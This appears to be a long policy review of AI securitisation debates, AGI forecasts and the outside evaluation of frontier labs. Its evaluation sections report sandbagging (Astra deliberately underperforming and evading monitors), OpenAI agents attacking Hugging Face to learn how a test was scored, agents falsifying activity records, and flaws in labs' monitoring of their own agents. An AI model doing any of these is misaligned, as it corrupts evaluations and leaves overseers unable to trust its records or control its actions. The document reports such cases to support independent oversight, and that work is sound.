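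Once there is a limit, engineers can turn it into a required failure rate. On one standard scale, a protective system at the lowest level may fail up to one in every ten times it is needed, and a system at the highest level no more than one in 10,000. The developer then makes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use and setting.

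Khlaaf and West say that AI companies use the term "safety case" differently. A safety case is supposed to show that a system meets an existing target, but Google DeepMind's safety framework describes setting the target on the basis of the safety case. Other companies propose to show that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", without giving a probability or defining catastrophe. The meaning of "red-teaming" has also changed. In cybersecurity it means staging a realistic attack to see whether an organisation can detect it and respond. In AI it usually means probing a model for harmful answers, which reveals little about how the model would perform inside a military targeting system.

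Khlaaf and West fear that officials will assume the familiar words imply familiar standards and approve systems that aren't fit for use. They point to Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to work out how to evaluate these models for defence. In their account, it looked at general capabilities instead of following traditional safety practice, and ended with a new unit for rapid experimentation. The Navy's chief information officer had warned that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities". They also cite the Israeli army's use of AI models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications in Gaza when choosing targets, although the models were known to be poor at Arabic.

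The complaint about vocabulary is convincing, but it is harder to show that the vocabulary caused the military to lower its standards. Armies have their own reasons for wanting new technology, and Khlaaf and West don't identify a system that would have failed the traditional tests but passed because of a lab's definition. They also group together people who want opposite things. Scher and colleagues, for instance, want a treaty to stop the development of more capable AI, so it would be strange to blame them for speeding up its adoption.

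Starr's method also doesn't suit some dangers. An engineer can measure how often a valve sticks, but nobody knows how often a model will help someone make a biological weapon. Tests of whether it can help at all may be the best evidence available, even if they don't amount to a "safety case".

### What three governments mean by safety

Governments also use the word in different ways. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) compared official EU, US and Chinese AI documents from 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, President Biden's 2023 executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

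They used software to record which terms appeared together within overlapping 15-word windows in each set of texts. The score for a pair of terms is log[P(x,y)/(P(x)P(y))] divided by −log P(x,y), where P(x) and P(y) are the shares of windows that contain each term and P(x,y) is the share that contains both. It runs from −1 to 1, and a positive score means that the terms appear together more often than they would by chance.

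| | Terms most closely tied to "safety" | How Guo and Zhang think policy treats AI |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Health (0.52), security (0.32) | A product that needs a certificate |
| United States | Robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34) | A system whose risks each sector manages |
| China | Stability (0.24), evaluation (0.23) | Infrastructure that the state must keep stable |

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments share a vocabulary but are regulating different things, so diplomats could agree on "AI safety" without agreeing on much. If they are right, securitisation leads to more than one kind of policy. In Europe it led to product categories, technical documents and inspectors, which are far from emergency government.

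The American result rests on very little text. "Robustness" and "reliability" each appear in only 15 windows in the paper's counts, which is what a single use of each word would produce. The Trump administration also reversed the executive order in January 2025. The European result is firmer, because "health" appears 83 times. But the method cannot show that any of the three governments securitised AI, because it only counts neighbouring words. Under the theory, securitisation requires someone to claim that survival is at stake and an audience to agree.

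Max thinks whether AI is securitised depends on who deals with the technology. He calls commercial systems "low AGI" and systems built for armies and intelligence agencies "high AGI". People tend to think concretely about what they know and abstractly about what is distant. An engineer who uses a model every day knows how it fails and will be hard to persuade that it threatens civilisation. An official thinking about a secret Chinese system has no such experience to weigh against his fears. A government can therefore make AI easier to securitise by classifying it, because fewer people will know enough to object. Max also describes how America's October 2022 chip export controls turned a commercial matter into a security one.

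Max predicts that countries will cooperate on commercial standards for a long time while competing over military systems. His main precedent is the energy trade between Russia and the European Union, which survived years of political crisis. That precedent has looked much weaker since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, after which Europe cut most of its imports of Russian pipeline gas. The employees' letter of July 2026 is also awkward for Max, because more than 1,000 people with direct experience of frontier AI were worried enough to sign it. He allows that warnings become more persuasive as the technology becomes more capable, which may explain the letter.

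### AGI realism

The best-known argument for treating AGI as a security matter is *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published in June 2024. He expected AGI as soon as 2027 and thought the first country to reach superintelligence would gain a decisive economic and military advantage. Two principles of his outlook, which he called AGI realism, are that superintelligence is a matter of national security and that America must lead. Amodei made a similar argument for export controls in early 2025, when he wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

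Critics of AGI realism doubt that a technological lead is worth so much. Most wars are limited, and political will often matters more than equipment. Afghanistan's economy was a tiny fraction of the size of America's, yet the Taliban returned to power after the United States spent $2.3 trillion on the war there. A lead in AI might also be temporary, and a rival with slightly weaker systems could still do great damage. If America openly sought permanent dominance, other countries would have more reason to resist, perhaps until military threats were the only way left to enforce AI safety abroad.

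Afghanistan is not a very good guide to superintelligence, which might make wars much easier to win. But the critics don't need to show that a lead would be useless. AGI realists are asking governments to accept a greater risk of conflict with China now in return for a later advantage, so they need to be fairly confident that the advantage would be large and lasting.

These critics want governments to be more selective about what they treat as a threat, not necessarily to ignore the danger. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, much of the American reaction was about the company being Chinese. The critics would rather have discussed the release of the model's weights, since a dangerous model that anyone can download is a problem whichever country it comes from. They think export controls can continue alongside cooperation on safety.

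### How the case against 2027 has aged

In *AI Timelines and National Security*, an article for the website Lawfare, Kannegieter (2024) objected to Aschenbrenner's date. He argued that leaders who believe a struggle for survival will be over in three years can justify almost anything, including nationalising the labs, restricting foreign researchers and banning some large models. He compared this to the Cold War, when fear of communism led the United States to support coups in Latin America and fight in Vietnam. In his view, another decade would make desperate measures unnecessary and give researchers time to work on safety.

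Kannegieter thought Aschenbrenner had made four assumptions without good evidence: that GPT-4 was about as capable as a bright high-school student, that language models could reason, that developers would not run short of data, and that someone would stop models from making things up. More than two years later, some of Kannegieter's doubts have held up better than others.

Of Kannegieter's doubts about AI, the one about reasoning has held up worst. He cited a set of abstract puzzles designed to test reasoning, on which the best model scored 43% in July 2024 and people averaged 84%. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a score of 97.5% in its report *Claude Opus 5*. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also from the foundation, reports that the best score on a newer, harder version rose from about 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September on the foundation's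 standard set-up. Kannegieter also wrote that models could produce snippets of code but failed when asked for simple adjustments. Models now write most of Anthropic's code. In his defence, he said that new tools and more time could solve these problems, and that scale alone would not be enough. Developers have added new training methods as well as computing power.

He cited an estimate that high-quality public data might run out by about 2028. That date has not arrived, and models have kept improving so far. His doubt about reliability has held up better. In September 2026, Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's research agents completed successfully.

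Kannegieter's technical case against AGI by 2027 is therefore much weaker than it was, though he may still turn out to be right about the date. His political warning doesn't depend on the technical case, because if AGI does arrive in 2027, leaders will be under the pressure he described.

### Secrecy, military ties and the risk of war

Secrecy is the harm critics mention most often. Hatz cites research on the first years of nuclear policy by Zaidi and Dafoe, who found that secrecy can badly damage both an organisation's own deliberations and the trust countries need to cooperate. Secrecy also excludes the public, because voters can't object to a risk they have never heard of.

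Labs and the military are already forming closer ties. The Pentagon has given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI awards worth up to $200 million, according to *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026). Such ties also affect how other countries see the companies, and China may see a lab as part of the American military even if the lab considers itself a business. When DeepMind's AlphaGo program reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the achievement as a sign of American state power, although a private company had built it.

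The worst possible result is a war that neither side wanted. Patell and Guest think it is far from clear that powerful AI could give the United States lasting dominance. But a rival might attack before the AI was ready if it believed that the AI could do this and that America would use it to destroy other governments. They suggest that the United States commit to restraint, for example by publicly promising to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty.

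Patell and Guest admit that such a promise would be hard to believe, because the gains from breaking it could be enormous and a later president might have different aims. The promise could still help. China probably isn't certain that dominance is possible or that America would abuse it, so a little reassurance might be enough to keep China from attacking. But a publicly announced race for AGI would make that reassurance harder to give.

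### Protecting a lab or winning a race

Governments still have good reasons to involve their security agencies. Hostile states have an obvious motive to steal frontier models, just as the Soviet Union did to spy on the Manhattan Project. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report which found that companies may need government help to prevent theft by well-resourced states. Some AI capabilities are also already dangerous, as the cyberattack results of 2026 showed, and governments would have to deal with them even if they avoided the word "security".

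The agencies also have skills and knowledge that are hard to find elsewhere. Testers need experts to judge whether a model's advice on nerve agents would work, and many of those experts work for governments. Hastings-Woodhouse also gives the example of CRITIC, a system for sending urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, around 1959, it cut the time such a message took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A lab that discovered a dangerous capability overnight might benefit from a similar system. Even Khlaaf and West want the armed forces to keep their established testing standards, so they object to the arms-race argument rather than to defence institutions in general.

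Protecting a lab is a different policy from trying to win an AI race, although politicians often defend both in the same words. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether a measure would still be worth taking if China stopped developing frontier AI. Guarding model weights would be, because criminals and other states could still steal them, and so would testing whether models can help someone make biological weapons. A crash programme to build AGI would lose its main purpose. A race also gives a lab a reason to test less, while good security may let it slow down without worrying that someone will steal its model and use it to get ahead.

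Efforts to protect AI labs can still turn into something more like a race. Security measures that keep out spies can also keep out evaluators and journalists, and a foreign government cannot easily tell whether a heavily guarded lab is being careful or building a weapon. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether the US government should centralise AGI development, suggests how a centralised project could limit these dangers. Technical staff could call an emergency halt, a board with legal authority would have to approve new training, and dissenters would have a protected channel. Another team would work on ways to verify an international agreement.

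She also wants the project's leaders to stay free to abandon the race if they find they can't build AGI safely. That is sensible advice, but leaders who got their budget by telling Congress that the country had to win would find it hard to follow.

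## How far policy can rely on a forecast

The case for costly measures and the accusation of hype depend on forecasts more than the other two positions do. Forecasters have published dates ranging from 2027 to 2116, partly because they were predicting different events.

### Where forecasts stand

Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. Its main milestone is the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. In August the group moved its forecasts slightly earlier and added a third forecaster, Brendan Halstead. It had published no newer forecast by late November.

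Other forecasts draw on more people. The website Metaculus combines its users' predictions, AI Impacts surveys AI researchers, and the Forecasting Research Institute questions a standing panel of experts. Sarma and colleagues compare results from all three in their RAND study.

| Who was asked | When | What they forecast | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median of mid-2028 |
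| Lifland | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median of mid-2030 |
| Halstead | August 2026 | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Metaculus users | Early 2026 | AGI, by the site's own criteria | Median of about 2033 |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 2023 | Machines that outperform humans at every task | Median of 2047 |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 2023 | Full automation of labour | Median of 2116 |
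| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | 2025 | AI's effect on society by 2040 | Median expert: comparable to a "technology of the century" |

The two answers from AI researchers are 69 years apart, although a machine that outperformed people at every task could presumably do every job. Deployment would take time, but probably not 69 years, and Sarma and colleagues attribute much of the gap to how the question was framed. Even with the same definition, different wording can move the median by 10 to 15 years. Metaculus needs checkable criteria, which tend to describe something narrower and easier than what most people mean by AGI, so its dates are probably too early for the broader idea.

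Better definitions would not remove all the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, by 2040. The question is about as clear as any on this subject can be, but a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter at 30%.

However, forecasts made in different ways have all moved toward earlier dates. The AI Impacts median for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2060 in 2022 and 2047 a year later. The Metaculus median fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, which compared the computing power available for AI with estimates of what the human brain uses, gave a median of around 2050, which updated data move to around 2030. Sarma and colleagues consider this shift a robust signal but give the specific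 dates a low rating. They also warn that forecasters and labs share social networks and incentives, so their errors may be correlated. Many of these people also read each other's work and react to the same new models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be.

### The record so far

Nobody has a track record at predicting AGI, because it hasn't happened yet. The closest substitute is a review of 95 past predictions about AI by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, which Sarma and colleagues cite. Armstrong and Sotala could not distinguish experts' predictions from those of non-experts, or from older predictions that had already failed. People tended to predict that AGI was 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they made the prediction. The 2023 survey median, 24 years away, fits that pattern. The AI Futures dates are earlier, so we will find out fairly soon whether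 they were right. Most of the older predictions were informal and had vague targets, so the review gives us reason to distrust experts' dates but little reason to expect AGI late.

Short-range forecasts are easier to check. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares 421 people's predictions with what had happened by the end of 2025.

| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
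|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: extremely hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
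| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

These forecasts were mostly good, though the one for FrontierMath was easier than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 model had raised the best score to 24% before some forecasters answered. The largest errors on the tests were underestimates, for hacking and computer use. The forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical and biological risk to "high", which it did. They were not inclined to expect slow progress, since half of them thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

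Forecasters who expected such machines by 2030 predicted test scores about as well as those who expected them later. A government therefore can't use a good record on next year's scores to decide whose long-range forecast to trust. Ege Erdil, whose median date for the automation of remote work is 2045, thinks such scores are weaker evidence of progress towards AGI than Lifland does, so the two could agree on every score in the table and still disagree by more than a decade on the date.

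The scores themselves warrant some caution. Sarma and colleagues recount that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced o3's result.

Over a longer period, the record of one-year forecasts is only fair. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, made 69 such predictions between 2018 and 2025. By its own grading, 33 were right, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong.

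Kokotajlo and Lifland also graded *AI 2027* themselves, in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They estimate that measurable progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Coding scores and OpenAI's valuation rose more slowly than they had predicted, while OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded their forecast of $18 billion. They also found an error in a graph they had published. METR's measure of how long a coding task AI can complete was rising at 66% of the pace shown on the graph, but at 104% of the pace their model had implied.

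The overall figure depends on the averaging method. If every prediction counts equally, the mean is 75% and the median 84%, but nearly half the predictions were about computing power. By August, AI Futures Project put the pace at 70–90%. Some of the scenario's political predictions had done worse. The scenario described China merging its AI projects into a national effort by mid-2026, which did not happen.

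This is a respectable result for such a detailed scenario, even allowing for its authors having done the grading. But it mostly covers the part in which AI gets steadily better at coding. Nothing that happened in 2025 could test the later part that worries people, in which AI that can automate coding leads to superintelligence within about a year.

Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved both later and earlier while AI kept improving. During 2025, his estimate for AGI went from about 2027 to about 2030, even as test scores rose sharply. Between the end of 2025 and April 2026, his date for the Automated Coder moved about 18 months earlier. A government that had tied its plans to his central estimate would have postponed them and then hurried to bring them forward.

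### How long a task AI can do

Much of the movement in April came from METR's time horizon. METR gives AI models software tasks that skilled people have also done, and estimates how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete half the time. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon, at the end of 2025, was nearly five hours. Time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and by April Kokotajlo and Lifland thought they were doubling every four months or so. The measure gets harder to use as models improve, because testers need tasks that would take a skilled person weeks or months. It also depends heavily on how reliable the model has to be. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, AI will have a time horizon of years or decades at 50% reliability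 and hours or days at 90%.

Nobody knows which time horizon an Automated Coder would need, either. According to AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required horizon from three years to one (at 80% reliability) because he was impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. His judgement may have been sensible, but it alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months if the horizon doubles every four months.

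### AI research done by AI

Sarma and colleagues say that the most relevant leading indicator of rapid progress is how much AI speeds up AI research. In August AI Futures Project adopted a version of this as its favourite forecasting method. It starts with "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. If U is today's uplift, A is the uplift at which the Automated Coder arrives and D is the doubling time in months, the wait is:

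D × log₂[(A − 1)/(U − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 at arrival, and a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives spring 2028. Evidence that Kokotajlo considered also gives figures of 4 and 1.04 for today's uplift. Starting from 4 moves the date to autumn 2027, and starting from 1.04 moves it to spring 2030.

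The 4 is an average from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff. The 1.04 is the bottom of the range in a METR study. METR thinks the study's results were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Surveys of staff can easily give results that are too high. In an earlier METR experiment, experienced programmers were 19% slower when they could use AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

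The AI Futures forecasters accept that Anthropic's staff probably overestimate the benefit. But reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, and they argue that this trend is still informative unless the exaggeration has been growing. That is a reasonable answer if the bias is constant, though the two figures aren't quite comparable, because the first was a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second was a geometric mean.

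They also found it encouraging that coding uplift, time horizons and AI companies' revenue all gave similar dates. However, the same people guessed the parameters for all three methods. They tried not to look at the results beforehand, but Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he chose his uplift parameters, and they admit that they may have been subconsciously biased. In a reply on the AI Futures Project blog, Lifland said that, apart from the models' parameters, the biggest reason his date differs from Kokotajlo's is probably "a pure vibes-level difference". Governments should keep in mind that a forecast can depend on intuition even when it uses a formula.

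Better data would help, but most of it belongs to the labs. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that the existing evidence is not good enough to forecast the automation of AI research. Outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release, and the first transparency laws for frontier AI don't focus on such automation. Epoch AI has tried another source, studying 7,524 changes to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to gauge how much engineering work went into them. This doesn't require asking OpenAI's staff, but it covers only one product and can't show what happens in the company's private research.

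Even perfect data on automation would not show whether AI was speeding up research. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI might do more and more of the research without making it go faster, because labs may need the extra help just to maintain their present pace. Anthropic's published figures on how much code its models write therefore can't settle the question. A lab would also have to show whether useful discoveries were arriving sooner, and how much of any improvement came from AI rather than from buying more chips.

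### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast of AGI can affect when AGI arrives, which Sarma and colleagues call reflexivity. Optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may slow it down. Their example is Moore's Law, which began as an observation about how quickly computer chips were improving. The industry then planned around it, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because any company that fell behind that pace expected to lose to its rivals.

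Warnings can have the same effect. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*. The group that wrote it wanted to alert people to the danger and now proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040. But an official who believes that superintelligence is near may decide to build it before China does, which could make it arrive sooner.

Reflexivity also makes forecasts harder to grade. Since August, AI Futures Project has stated that its dates assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. They leave out government limits and voluntary delays such as Anthropic's postponement of its next training run. A forecast of 2028 therefore describes what might happen if nobody slows AI down, which isn't the same as what the forecasters expect. If a government does slow AI down and the forecast event hasn't happened by the end of 2028, it won't know for certain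 whether the forecast was wrong or its policy worked.

Forecasters could make this less of a problem by predicting what would happen under different policies. Sarma and colleagues think officials have made little use of forecasts partly because they can't tell from a bare probability what their own decisions would change. The newest AI Futures model is a step in this direction because it simulates the training of the leading AI system, which lets users estimate how much a limit on computing power would delay the later milestones. Such estimates address what a government needs to know, though they will be no better than the model's assumptions.

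### Planning for a range of dates

These forecasts are good enough to show that governments should prepare for powerful AI within a few years, but not to show which year it will arrive. Sarma and colleagues compare the problem to military planning, in which defence officials work out how they would respond to a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* argues that policymakers often see what could happen but fail to plan for the hardest version of it, as when Russia's invasion of Ukraine upset the Biden administration's hopes for stable relations with Moscow.

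Planning for the worst costs much less than acting as if it were certain, and a range of forecast dates helps policymakers tell the two apart. An inspection system that takes three years to build would be ready at the end of 2029 if work started at the end of 2026. Halstead gives about a 60% chance that the Automated Coder will have arrived by then. Waiting for more certainty would be a serious mistake on his forecast, though a few years' delay would probably do little harm on the 2023 survey's median of 2047. A government that can't choose between these forecasts can still design the system, train some inspectors and test the equipment now, and leave the most expensive and intrusive stage until there is more evidence.

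Some of the risks from AI don't depend on when AGI arrives. At a January 2026 meeting held by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), members of Congress and experts in security and industry broadly agreed that increasingly capable AI could pose serious risks, even though timelines are uncertain and people dispute what AGI means. These risks would grow as AI gained particular abilities, so a government could prepare for each ability without first deciding when AGI would arrive.

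Waiting a little longer is unlikely to settle the matter. In February, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be very confident about whether AI would begin its rapid rise to superintelligence in 2027. But the case for urgent and costly measures would be much weaker if the leading companies still needed their software engineers in 2030, or if AI did nearly all the coding for several years without speeding up research. A quiet 2028 would be weaker evidence, because in April even Kokotajlo saw about a 50% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive after the middle of that year.

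People who think current methods can't produce AGI should reconsider if models that cost $10 billion or more to train could reliably solve long, unfamiliar problems. Narayanan and Kapoor already expect models to keep improving, so changing their minds would take different evidence, such as organisations across the economy changing quickly and productivity rising as a result. For someone who supports only no-regret measures, the most important evidence would be independent confirmation that AI was greatly speeding up AI research, which is close to one of RAND's proposed triggers. None of this evidence would address the objections to securitisation.

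## Outside evaluation of frontier labs

In early November 2026, METR published something close to independent confirmation that AI was speeding up AI research. The nonprofit, which measures how long a task AI can complete, had spent months studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers. It concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The true figure could be between about 1.3 and 3 times, and METR thought that AI's work on AI research probably explained most of the increase. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR as saying that some of the findings that most informed its view of the risk had been redacted.

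Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would have given away commercial secrets and might have shown other companies how to go faster. The second reason is a good one if the speed is dangerous, but readers can't tell which redactions were made for that reason. They have to trust METR, which depends on Anthropic for access. Almost everyone considers outside evaluation useful, but its usefulness depends largely on terms of access and redaction like these.

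### What different evaluators can see

Most outside evaluators test a model through an interface that the developer provides, often shortly before release. They give the model tasks and study its answers. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and published a summary each time. Some developers also supply a version without the usual safeguards, so that evaluators can learn what the model can do, including on tasks it would normally refuse. The evaluators still can't see how the developer trained the model or how the developer's own staff use it.

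This method becomes less reliable as models get better at recognising tests. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of OpenAI's o3 model in which the share of cases where the model remarked that it might be taking a test rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. OpenAI has also found that its newer model Astra can deliberately do badly on a test when told to, and that monitors designed to catch this can miss it. A low score on a test of dangerous abilities is therefore less reassuring than it used to be.

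METR relies mainly on donors, who promised it about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Some evaluators work under confidentiality agreements, which give the developer a say in what the public learns. METR got better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and let it publish without their approval. METR could state that, except where the report said otherwise, no redaction had removed anything important to its conclusions, which it could not state about its November report on Anthropic.

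A different kind of evaluator checks what a company says about its own safety. Frontier labs publish frameworks that describe which dangers they test for and how they will respond, and some also publish reports on the risks they have found. The reviewer reads such a report, sometimes along with unpublished evidence, and judges whether its conclusions follow. METR has reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is reviewing the latest report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons and will need Anthropic's approval to publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Such reviewers may never learn about a problem the company did not write down. A reviewer who checks only compliance may also have to approve a company that follows a weak framework perfectly. In formal audits, the company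 usually chooses and pays the auditor.

CAISI in the United States and UK AISI in Britain are taxpayer-funded government bodies that test AI models under voluntary agreements with the companies. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user, and later found two new security flaws in it. UK AISI tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse. According to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*, UK AISI could use unreleased versions of models, some with protections removed, and read internal policies. It produced more than a dozen vulnerability reports.

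That is much more than most private evaluators see through an interface. But these accounts of the testing come from OpenAI, which had reason to present it as a success, and CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing its own assessments by late 2026. An agency that is financially independent of a company can also still depend on its goodwill, because the company can withdraw from a voluntary agreement.

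In an embedded assessment, evaluators get employee-like access, usually while working in the company's offices. They can question staff, read internal records and test live systems. This can be safer for the company than giving outsiders remote access, because sensitive material doesn't have to leave the building. METR disclosed in 2026 that attackers had stolen a key to some publicly available models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

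### Three visits in 2026

In March 2026, David Rein, a METR employee, finished the first embedded assessment of a frontier lab. He spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its own AI agents. METR (2026) reports that Anthropic gave him substantial access to internal systems and made staff available to answer questions. He found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic soon fixed some of them, one within 24 hours. None of them severely undermined the main claims of Anthropic's report on whether its Claude Opus 4.6 model might sabotage the company's work.

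METR thought at least one flaw would have been very hard to notice without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. This is good evidence that working inside a company reveals things that testing through an interface would miss. But the exercise was small, and in its account METR does not mention any check on whether alerts reached the right people in time, or any formal procedure for what would happen if Anthropic refused to fix something.

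The first assessment at OpenAI to become public was an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, into why OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. Their three investigators planned to spend two days on site but spent six, because they had further questions and needed better data. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work to examine, and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had used. They concluded that one of the main motives for the attack was to find out how the test was scored.

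Three people could not read all this, so they gave much of the analysis to other AI agents, at a cost of about $400,000. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the results were often "wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The investigators could not question the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. They estimated that the transcripts were missing about 10% of the agents' activity, and that the agents had falsified some of the records in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed. OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. The report is probably the best outside account of the attack that anyone could have written in six days, but it relies on an incomplete record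 supplied by the company under investigation.

METR and Redwood were also working at OpenAI on a less urgent project. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from each organization tested the company's system for monitoring its own agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that did not mark OpenAI's redactions. OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

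Both exercises on monitoring found flaws that the company had missed, and each took one or two people only three weeks. That is a strong argument for more of this work, and it suggests that many flaws remain to be found.

### How GovAI would run an embedded assessment

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* sets out seven questions that a company and its evaluators should settle before work begins, and recommends an answer to each. Most of its authors work at GovAI, a research centre for AI governance.

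| Question | Main options | GovAI's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What should evaluators examine? | Monitoring of the company's own AI agents; limits on what those agents can do; whether models behave as intended | All three, as a minimum |
| How should they gather information? | Testing systems; talking to staff; reading documents | All three, with access equal to that of employees doing similar work |
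| How long should they stay? | A fixed period; until they finish; continuously | Continuously |
| When should they visit, if they can't stay? | When the company chooses; on a schedule; after certain events; unannounced | On a schedule, with extra visits after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms should apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree on all four in advance, with no significant commercial ties or payments that depend on the findings |
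| What should the public learn? | Nothing; that a review took place; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who should hear about serious problems? | Nobody in particular; a senior employee; the board; a government body | A senior employee responsible for safety, then the board or a similar body, and eventually government |

The case Charnock and colleagues make for a continuous presence is stronger because labs change quickly. Labs keep giving new models to their staff and changing what agents can access, so a finding from March may be out of date by June. American regulators already station at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant and keep a permanent presence at the largest banks. Embedded evaluators may become reluctant to criticise people they have shared an office with for years, so GovAI suggests that colleagues based outside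 the company review their findings. This would take more people, and the field has few qualified evaluators.

The quarterly reports would set out the evidence as well as the conclusions. A company could remove sensitive information but not findings it disliked, and the evaluators would say whether the redacted information mattered to their conclusions. The company would then publish a plan showing which recommendations it accepted and why it rejected the others. These rules would have helped only partly with METR's November report on Anthropic. Readers would have known that important evidence was missing, as they do now, but they still couldn't have judged it.

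GovAI's plan for escalation is more cautious. A named senior employee would be responsible for responding to the findings, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body. Reports to government would come later, for cases where the company's own oversight had failed, because a company might refuse to host evaluators who could report it. This concession is realistic for a voluntary scheme, but until governments have a role, evaluators whose warnings the board ignored could do little except publish what they were allowed to.

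### Who has started work since October

In September, as part of the debate over slowing AI development, Amodei and Altman both promised to admit embedded evaluators. Anthropic's evaluators have started work. The company said on 15 October that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues who work on the risks of misaligned AI.

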